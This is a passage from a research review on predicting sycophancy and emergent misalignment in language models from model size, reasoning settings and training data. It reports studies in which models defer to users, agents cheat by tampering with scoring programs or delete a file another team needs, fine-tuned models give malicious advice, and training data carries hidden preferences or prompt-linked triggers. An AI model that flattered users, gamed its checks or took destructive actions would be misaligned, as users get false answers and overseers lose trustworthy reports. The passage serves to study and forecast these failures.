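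Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* and reached the opposite conclusion. They recorded how many turns each model lasted in a five-turn conversation before it gave way. In the debate test, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving an argument. In the other two tests, the user's questions contained a stereotype or a false premise that the model was supposed to challenge. The table shows the average number of turns for ten of the models, with higher numbers meaning more resistance.

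| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
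| o3-mini (reasoning) | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model lasted longer on every test, though the two Llama models also belong to different releases, so size is not their only difference. Size was much less predictive across families. On stereotypes, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma lasted longer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

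The debate test and Blank and colleagues' test may have given conflicting results because both partly measure how well a model follows instructions. In the debate, the model is instructed to keep its position, so a model that follows instructions well will resist the user. Several of Blank and colleagues' objections include an order for the model to correct itself, so the same ability could make it give in. Neither group tested this explanation, but changing the prompt had a very large effect in the debate. When Hong and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B to reason as a person named Andrew, it kept its position for 4.02 turns instead of 0.83, longer than the 14-billion-parameter model did with the ordinary prompt.

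A model's score on a sycophancy test can also depend on what it knows. Hong and colleagues took the cases where models had failed to point out a false premise and asked them directly whether the premise was true. The models recognized it as false in 51 to 75 percent of these cases, depending on the model. The remaining failures could reflect ignorance. Larger models usually know more, so they could look less sycophantic on such a test without being any more willing to contradict a user.

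Even within one developer's range, the larger model doesn't always resist pressure better. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) found that, on science questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone predicting resistance from size therefore needs to know at least the model's family and the type of test, and may still get the direction wrong.

### A strong correlation from six models

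In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested six open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They found a correlation of −0.96 between the logarithm of a model's size and its sycophancy rate, one of the strongest correlations in this literature. The smallest model had the highest rate.

Each model scored how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits of fantasy characters matched their written descriptions, and explained its scores. Shah and colleagues count an evaluation as sycophantic if the score is at least 70 out of 100 but the explanation covers less than 30 percent of the description's key details, weighted by how distinctive they are. They exclude explanations that mostly copy the description. No user states an opinion or objects to anything, so this measures unsupported praise and provides little evidence about deference or capitulation.

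| Model | Parameters (billions) | Sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 0.45 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 | 10.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 6.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

The large number of portraits makes each model's rate precise, but the correlation still rests on only six models. A standard way to find its margin of error is to convert the correlation r to

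z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is −1.99 and the standard error is 0.58, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from −3.12 to −0.85. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.996 to −0.69. This calculation treats the six models as a random sample from some larger population, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

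Much of the correlation comes from the smallest model, which has about a ninth as many parameters as the next smallest. Without it, the correlation is −0.71, and the interval runs from −0.98 to +0.46. The results for the remaining five models are therefore compatible with a strong negative relationship, no relationship, or a moderate positive one.

The straight line that best fits all six models is

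sycophancy rate = 18.4 − 5.0 × ln(billions of parameters),

with the rate in percent. For a new model with 7 billion parameters, it predicts 8.7 percent. The 95 percent interval for a single new model runs from about 3 to 14 percent, which includes all five of the larger models in the table. A forecaster who knows the exact size can therefore say little more than that the new model will probably resemble others between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The two existing 7-billion-parameter models already differ by a factor of almost two. A line fitted without LLaVA-1.6 would have predicted 9.5 percent for it, over half as much again as its actual rate of 6.0.

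The line fails for much larger models, reaching zero at about 40 billion parameters and giving a rate of −3 percent at 72 billion. A curve that levels off would avoid impossible values, but six small models provide almost no information about where it should level off.

A new model may also come from a family unlike any in the sample. The six models come from different developers and differ in size, data and release date, so any of these could produce the correlation. In an invented example, one developer has models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and sycophancy rates of 10 and 14 percent. Another, with better training data, has models with 70 and 140 billion parameters and rates of 4 and 8 percent. The correlation between log size and sycophancy is about −0.68 over all four models, yet within each family the larger model's rate is 4 points higher. Someone who relied on the correlation would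 expect the next larger model from either developer to be less sycophantic, although sycophancy rises with size in both families.

The correlation with size also depends on the measure. Shah and colleagues calculated a "bluffing coefficient" from the same responses by taking the model's score, subtracting the share of details confirmed in the explanation, and adding the share described there as missing. Its correlation with size was only −0.74 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

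### Reasoning switched on or off

Turning a model's reasoning on or off does not change its weights, so any difference in its answers must come from the change in prompt or setting, including the reasoning it writes.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to answer questions either directly or after reasoning step by step. Some prompts also suggested a wrong answer, attributed to either the user or a Stanford professor. The table shows how often models adopted the suggestion on questions they had answered correctly without it.

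| Model | User's suggestion: direct → reasoning (%) | Professor's suggestion: direct → reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 |

Reasoning lowered the rate in five models, often by more than half. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it raised the rate for both kinds of suggestion. Because o3-mini reasons privately even when the prompt asks for a direct answer, its figures measure only the effect of also asking it to write out steps.

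Reasoning can also make sycophancy harder to notice. When a model moved towards the suggested answer on a factual question, its reasoning often contained contradictions, calculation errors or invented facts that supported that answer. On questions without a correct answer, it tended to argue one side and leave out the drawbacks. Yet Feng and colleagues found that this reasoning hardly differed in length, vocabulary, grammar or tone from reasoning written without a suggestion. A user who skimmed it might mistake the conclusion for an independent judgment.

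Faulty reasoning of this kind seems to cause wrong answers. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, studied models that reason about images. When pressure from a user had led a model to a wrong answer, they replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written before the pressure and let it answer again. On mathematics problems with figures, the models returned to the correct answer in 79.2 percent of these cases.

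Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested three Chinese models with reasoning on and off. They used 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real searches and allowed the models to answer "uncertain". Sometimes the user stated a belief, either right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly, with "uncertain" counted as not correct. The last column is a simple measure of deference: accuracy when the user's belief was right minus accuracy when it was wrong.

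| Model and setting | No belief | Wrong belief | Right belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning off | 53.3 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning on | 61.3 | 56.1 | 71.0 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 56.7 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 9.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, reasoning off | 44.3 | 42.1 | 52.7 | 10.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, reasoning on | 62.8 | 63.0 | 73.1 | 10.1 |

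Liu and colleagues focus on whether a model keeps its correct answers when the user states a wrong belief. By that measure, reasoning hurt Qwen and helped the other two models. The last column is less favorable to DeepSeek. With reasoning off, a stated belief lowered its accuracy by 3 to 4 points whether the belief was right or wrong, mainly because the model gave more uncertain answers. With reasoning on, DeepSeek kept more of its correct answers but also deferred more to the user, so its accuracy depended much more on whether the user was right.

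Wrong beliefs swayed the models most on questions where they were initially uncertain. When given a wrong belief, all three models switched to a wrong answer on a larger share of these questions with reasoning on than with it off, up to 56.1 percent for Qwen. However, Qwen was initially uncertain on only 9.5 percent of questions with reasoning on, compared with 26.2 percent with it off. The smaller set may have contained the hardest questions, which could explain part of the increase.

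The English and Chinese results are compatible because they concern different models, questions and ways of turning reasoning on. However, they rule out a general forecast that reasoning will reduce sycophancy. That forecast would have been wrong for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Plus, and whether it would have been right for DeepSeek depends on the measure.

### Models trained to reason

Training a model to reason changes its weights, so it can also affect answers the model gives without reasoning. Hong and colleagues compared two reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same developers. DeepSeek R1 lasted longer than DeepSeek V3 on all three of their tests, and o3-mini lasted longer than GPT-4o. The DeepSeek pair is more informative because both models started from the same base model, whereas OpenAI has not published how o3-mini and GPT-4o are related.

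Even the DeepSeek comparison combines two effects, because R1 had different post-training from V3 and also wrote out its reasoning during the test. To separate them, researchers would need to test checkpoints from before and after reasoning training, each with and without reasoning. If the later checkpoint gave in less even when both answered directly, training would have changed the model's immediate responses. If the two differed only when they reasoned, the benefit would depend on the reasoning.

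Switching reasoning on and off in a released model provides only two of these four measurements. Developers can train both modes together, so a model with its reasoning turned off is not the same as one that never had reasoning training. Turning off Qwen-Plus's reasoning shows how the model behaves in its faster mode, but not how it would have behaved under a different recipe. Measurements within a single model lineage come closer to isolating the effect of training. In Olmo 3, the RLVR stage raised agreement with opinions but hardly changed capitulation in Blank and colleagues' test.

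Models with reasoning training also vary widely in how often they give in to a user's pressure. All five models that Islam and colleagues tested write out reasoning before they answer. When the pressure was in the same message as the question, they gave the user's wrong answer at rates from 17 percent (Gemini 3 Flash) to 60 percent (Mistral Small 4). The ranking changed when the pressure came after a first answer. Grok 4.2's rate fell from 37 to 11 percent, the lowest of the five, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40 to 51 percent.

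### How much current models differ

Models released at about the same time can differ greatly in sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models from seven developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations designed to elicit it. Failure rates ranged from 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five of the models failed about half the time or more.

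A low sycophancy rate is not always a sign of good judgment, because a model can also be too cold. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic of the eight models, failed 26.4 percent of the 110 FIGS conversations in which some validation of the user is appropriate, while the others failed at most 5.5 percent. An instruction to put accuracy first raised every model's failure rate on these conversations, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent.

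*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar trade-off on factual questions. Of two Anthropic models, Opus 5 changed its answer to match a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rate rose to only 27 percent for Opus 5 but to 98 percent for Sonnet 5. These figures include cases where the change would have been justified. Opus 5's low sycophancy rate therefore seems to come largely from a general tendency to keep its answers, much like the firmness Yao and colleagues measured in smaller models.

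Models differ even more in how often they cheat when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. An agent might cheat, for example, by tampering with the program that scores its work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) cites the same tracker and reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

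The developer's name gives some information here, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, but it did not distinguish the two Google models. The measure also has to record how often a model cheats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated at least once, so a yes-or-no measure would not have distinguished them.

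Average sycophancy has not clearly risen in recent years. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, the user described a decision and which way they were leaning. Another language model counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply. All 54 models gave more arguments for it than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the rise since 2024 was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

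This result does not rule out a slow increase, and it covers only first replies. In FIGS, 94 percent of the failures came after the first reply, so newer models could have become more sycophantic in long conversations without affecting this trend. Conlon and Schwardmann also gave replies with no arguments on either side a neutral score of 50 percent. This happened in about a quarter of cases and may have made the models look more alike. Still, given the flat trend, a forecaster has no good reason to expect a new model to be more sycophantic just because it is newer.

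### What released models can tell a forecaster

Comparisons of released models are most useful for estimating how common a behavior is. Someone who knew only that a new assistant came from a major developer could reasonably expect it to fail about half of the FIGS sycophancy conversations, though the actual rate could be much higher or lower. These comparisons can also disprove general rules. OLMo 2 alone shows that larger models do not always capitulate more, and drawing that conclusion doesn't require knowing its training recipe.

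Comparisons of released models are much less useful for explaining why models differ. When recipes are secret, a researcher can't adjust for differences in the data, the teacher models or the grading rules, all of which changed behavior substantially in controlled experiments. Even with complete recipes, there would be too few models to separate the effects of these differences. Shah and colleagues' six models come from six developers, so a formula that gave each developer its own effect would fit all six rates perfectly and leave nothing for size to explain. Hong and colleagues' 17 models come from only six families, and models in the same family often share data and training methods, so they provide less independent evidence than 17 unrelated models would.

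A fairer test of a forecasting rule would leave out all of one developer's models, fit the rule to the rest, and predict the ones left out. This would show whether the rule works for an unfamiliar family, whereas leaving out one model at a time still fits the rule to that model's close relatives. Even a close relative can be a poor guide, since the cheating rates of Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by 55 percentage points.

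## Forecasts made from the training data before training

Comparisons of released models usually leave out the training data, which was the most important part of the recipe in many of the controlled experiments. A developer who has chosen a dataset but not yet trained on it can try to predict its effects by reading the examples, having another model read them, or running them through the starting model and examining its activations. Emergent misalignment is hard to predict with any of these methods, since it involves a model misbehaving on unrelated subjects after training on data with one narrow flaw.

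### Narrow flaws with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts that they discovered this by accident. They had not foreseen it, even though they knew what the data contained.

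In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. They argue that the effect is surprising because people describe the data and the result in very different terms ("producing insecure code" and "being generally evil").

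Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into separate features, and found one that was active in every misaligned model they examined. They call it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Flawed data may therefore bring out a kind of character that the model learned about in pretraining.

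Forecasting is still hard under this account, because how harmful the data looks is a poor guide to how misaligned the model becomes. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), models trained on a harmless dataset of aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9 percent). The rate was 4.0 percent in an earlier experiment with deliberately harmful code.

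Some of this inconsistency may come from the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the test questions, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. Seemingly irrelevant details of the data can matter too. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent effect came from a difference in response length. This is a reason for caution about a similar result from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who found that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. A forecast that certain data will misalign a model is too vague to check unless it names the failure and the test.

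### Five thousand forecasting questions

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions that meet this requirement. Each asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy, concealing uncertainty, harmful compliance and excessive refusal.

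Ten of the datasets contain 1,000 responses that all show one flaw in one subject, such as business advice that praises unsound plans. GPT-5 checked that a safety reviewer would not flag these responses. Six more contain accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real collections, UltraChat and Dolci (the post-training data of Olmo 3), and flawed examples make up between zero and 50 percent of each dataset.

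To find out what happened after training, the team gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode. Each question has one misaligned option, and the model answered it 20 times. A case counts as having gone wrong if it meets two conditions. The model must choose misaligned options significantly more often than before training, and the increase must exceed a floor:

floor = average change after harmless training + K × standard deviation of that change.

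The team measured the harmless changes by training the same model on the six factual datasets, and set K separately for each model so that changes from harmless training would rarely exceed the floor. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy rate by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2. The floor is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3 points, so a rise of 1 point doesn't count even if it is statistically significant.

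For the final test, Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine datasets, so a forecaster had to predict how stronger models would respond to new data. This gave 426 test cases, of which 95 (22 percent) went wrong. Six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, which limits how varied the data are.

Leading language models did poorly when asked directly to forecast failures. They received the definition of the failure, sample questions, 100 training examples and the target model's failure rate before training. The 17 models tested had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The target models scored 0.45 when forecasting their own behavior, but they were weaker than the other forecasters, so the low score may reflect poor forecasting skill rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

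Forecasts by three leading models improved to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the models were also shown how the same data had changed weaker models. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results. A developer could get this information by training one cheap model on the candidate dataset, but the forecast would then no longer be based on the data alone.

### A forecaster with four signals

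Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into parts. Their forecaster computes four signals before any training on the new dataset:

- the base rate, which is how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs;
- coherence, a score for how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure;
- spillover, the highest coherence score the dataset gets for any of the failures;
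- the starting rate, which is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned option.

To produce the coherence score, one language model reads a sample of 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, searches the rest and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model reads the report and some of the raw examples, then scores the dataset for each failure. The forecast includes spillover because emergent misalignment is broad. For example, a dataset that strongly encourages deception may also make a model sycophantic. Across the datasets, spillover correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared.

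A logistic regression combines the signals. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average over the training cases:

z = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × spillover − 0.19 × starting rate,

probability = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If every signal is average, the forecast is 12 percent. If coherence and spillover are both one standard deviation above average, z rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48 percent. If the failure's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 71 percent.

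Coherence and spillover have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can give one too much weight and offset it with the other. The negative weight on coherence therefore does not mean that consistently bad data are safer. Removing either variable changes the AUROC by about 0.01 or less.

The table compares forecasters on the 426 test cases. The first row is calculated from the share of cases that went wrong. Inkling is an open model from the company Thinking Machines.

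| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22 percent | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| Inkling, asked directly | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Base rate alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Four signals, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Given the same four signals as the regression, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so far off that always forecasting 22 percent would have scored better. A developer who wants usable probabilities, not just a ranking, needs a formula fitted to past outcomes.

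The base rate does surprisingly well in this table because some failures are much more common than others. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets. When Chen and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each failure mode and averaged the results, the base rate scored exactly 0.5 and the four signals scored 0.79.

The forecaster gives GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model nearly the same forecast for the same data, because the first three signals don't depend on the model and the starting rate has little weight. Among the training cases, the dataset accounted for more of the variation in outcomes (33 percent) than the model (19 percent) or the failure mode (8 percent). The remaining 40 percent came from noise or from how particular models reacted to particular datasets, which the forecaster has almost no way to predict.

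The published range for the AUROC of 0.801, from 0.774 to 0.827, is also too narrow. It was calculated as if the 426 cases were independent, but they come from only 27 training runs, and cases from the same run share a model and a dataset. When the team divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC varied from 0.71 to 0.90.

### Turning a forecast into a decision

Always forecasting 22 percent would give a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The four-signal forecaster scored 0.134, an improvement of about 23 percent that still leaves most of the uncertainty.

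A developer has to turn the probability into a choice, such as whether to review a dataset before training on it. The forecaster's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on cases that went wrong and on cases that did not, was 69.7 percent. If it classified 70 percent of each group correctly, then out of 1,000 cases, 220 of which go wrong, it would flag 154 of those 220 and 234 of the other 780. About 40 percent of the flagged cases (154 of 388) would go wrong, compared with 11 percent of the unflagged cases (66 of 612).

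If a review reliably prevents the failure, it is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the chance of failure times the cost of failure. The flag therefore changes the decision only when a review costs between 11 and 40 percent as much as a failure. If a review costs $1,000 and a failure costs $5,000, for example, the break-even chance of failure is 20 percent, so the developer should review flagged cases and let the others through. If a failure costs $20,000, the break-even chance is 5 percent, and it is better to review everything.

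A different cut-off would change these figures. A forecaster that flagged 90 percent of the bad cases and passed 50 percent of the harmless ones would have the same balanced accuracy, but only 5 percent of the cases it passed would be bad. That cut-off would suit a developer for whom a missed failure is very harmful.

Most training runs have 16 cases, each concerning one failure mode. With the 70 percent figures, a run with no failures would still get about five false flags on average (16 × 0.3). A developer who rejected every dataset with at least one flag would therefore reject many harmless ones. Deciding in advance which failures matter most for the product would be more practical.

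### Using forecasts to clean the data

A forecast can also show which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the forecasts and the reasons for them, had it delete examples that showed a predicted failure, and repeated the process until no forecast exceeded its normal level. They tried this on 1,000 UltraChat examples that had passed content moderation, and the model deleted 244. The table shows how much training increased the rate of misaligned choices, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes. The last column shows the increase when the team instead deleted 244 examples at random.

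| Model | All data | Forecast-based deletion | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Deletion guided by forecasts helped all three models, but it helped GPT-4.1 less than random deletion did. Only the small Qwen model clearly improved enough to matter. UltraChat probably contains little harmful material to remove. When sycophantic business advice replaced a tenth of the data, the same method cut the increase by 26 percent for Qwen and 59 percent for Nemotron.

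Cleaning the training data showed no clear benefit in more realistic tests. The team used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model converses with another and a judge scores how concerning the second model's behavior is, from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, the original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82. It averaged 2.95 after training on all the UltraChat examples and 2.91 after training on the cleaned set, and this difference of 0.04 is indistinguishable from zero.

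The benchmark's outcomes all come from multiple-choice questions, so a forecaster could predict them well without being able to predict what a model does in a long conversation.

### Signals from inside the model

The methods so far treat the target model as a black box. A developer with access to its activations can instead measure how the model represents the data.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed one such method in *Persona Vectors*. They have a model write responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and responses that do not. The persona vector is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. To forecast the effect of a dataset, they measure how far its responses lie along this vector and compare them with the model's own responses to the same prompts:

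signal = average position of the training responses − average position of the model's own responses.

If the training responses lie further in the sycophantic direction than the responses the model would have written, training should make the model more sycophantic. The comparison matters because a dataset can contain some flattery, but less than the model already produces. The method needs a separate vector for each trait, so it can't be used to predict a failure that nobody thought to look for.

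Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the general task Data2Behavior and avoid defining a trait in advance. They run every training example through the untrained model, record the activations at its last token, and average them. They then ask the model test questions while adding this average to its activations at every layer:

new activation = original activation + k × average activation of the training data.

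The model's answers under this influence are the forecast. The team tested it on datasets with a hidden preference, like those Cloud and colleagues had studied. The examples never mention the favored animal, place or politician, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each favorite.

| Hidden preference | Before training (%) | Forecast (%) | After training (%) |
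|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Two of the forecasts are close. The third is in the right direction but misses almost the entire effect, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also cut the model's preference for New York, to 0.8 percent, so the fall seems to be a side effect of fine-tuning rather than of the hidden preference.

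The way the team chose k may also make such a fall impossible to forecast. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best" result, which seems to mean the highest rate. In their safety tests, training on harmless instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8 to 44.9 percent. The method forecast 46.9 percent with k at 1 and 52.1 percent with k at 2, and the paper reports the second forecast, although the first was closer. Because setting k to 0 leaves the model unchanged, the highest forecast can never be below the starting rate. A developer using the method before training would need a rule for choosing k that doesn't depend on whether training raises or lowers the rate.

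The method takes about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training the same model. Four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise. But every example in that dataset carried the preference, and the team did not test mixtures of biased and ordinary data, where averaging over the examples could hide the signal.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made forecasts for something closer to a real recipe. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data and then used a sparse autoencoder to analyze the preference data for the DPO stage. They grouped pairs of responses on similar subjects, as well as features that tend to appear together. For each combination, they calculated

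signal = (how much more often the features appear in chosen than in rejected responses within the group) − (the same difference in all other pairs).

The subtraction removes differences that apply to the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. A positive signal predicts that DPO will make the features more common in the model's responses.

The predicted changes in internal features matched the actual changes after the DPO stage with an R² of 0.9. A second version of the method groups the data by prompt content to predict changes that affect only certain requests. Its R² was 0.58, perhaps because many of these groups contain only about 0.1 percent of the data. Both figures are for internal features on prompts from the training data, so they don't show that the method can predict 90 percent of the variation in a behavior such as sycophancy.

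Some of the method's behavioral predictions were nonetheless correct. The signals suggested that the preference data would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model refused fewer unsafe requests, as well as fewer harmless ones. The same happened with three other models, including the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which agrees with the increase in unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues measured after DPO. The method also found a group of examples that favored sycophantic answers to speculative physics questions, and the trained model praised users more when they asked such questions.

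The analysis was less informative about sycophancy in general. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic examples outside the physics group, and DPO only slightly changed the model's scores on general sycophancy tests. But in Blank and colleagues' tests, training on the same preference data sharply increased one kind of capitulation. The ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates predicted this increase better than the content of the preference pairs did.

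### When the effects of data do not add up

Screening each part of a dataset separately and combining the parts that pass does not guarantee a safe dataset. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model. Testing a part by training a model on it can also be misleading, because the part's effect depends on the rest of the data.

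Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make a flaw worse. They trained Qwen3 8B on examples of reward hacking, in which the assistant games the stated criterion for success. Each example came with a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such prompts hoping that the model will connect the bad behavior with the instruction and behave well without it.

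After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under that special prompt, up from 4.3 percent before training. The team then replaced 80 percent of the examples with the original model's honest answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary assistant prompt. The total number of examples stayed the same, but the misalignment rate under the special prompt rose to 15.7 percent. The rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5 percent, so a test without the special prompt would have missed the problem.

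The likely reason is that the clean examples provide a contrast. When every example has both the task and the special prompt, the model has no way to tell which of them goes with the bad behavior. Clean examples of the same task show that the prompt makes the difference. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when the trigger (here, the special prompt) is present is

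L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m)),

where n is the number of flawed examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean tasks resemble the flawed ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 flawed examples, L is 3 percent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 percent, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3 percent.

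An experiment with number sequences gave similar results. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. Training for the same number of steps on only the original lists did not make it answer in German.

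The closeness of the match also mattered in the reward-hacking experiment. The misalignment rate was 9.7 percent with general instructions as the clean data and 6.0 percent with mathematics problems, which was no higher than without clean data. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, with flawed data made for the experiment, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary datasets. But their results show that diluting flawed data does not always make it safer. A forecaster that scores a dataset by the average harmfulness of its examples would have predicted the wrong direction.

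A forecast based on data from one training stage can also miss interactions between stages. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of questionable fan fiction from their preference data, but DPO still tended to increase the behavior. They found many more such examples in the SFT data and suggest that DPO amplified what the model had already learned from them.

Most of these methods have been tested only on small fine-tuning runs. AlignmentForecastBench uses only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with 1,000 examples per run, whereas a full recipe such as Olmo 3's has millions of SFT examples, followed by DPO and RLVR. Reading a sample is also less reliable at that scale. Some of the groups that Bhalla and colleagues found make up 0.1 percent of a dataset. If a harmful pattern is that rare, a random sample of 200 examples has an 82 percent chance of containing none of it.

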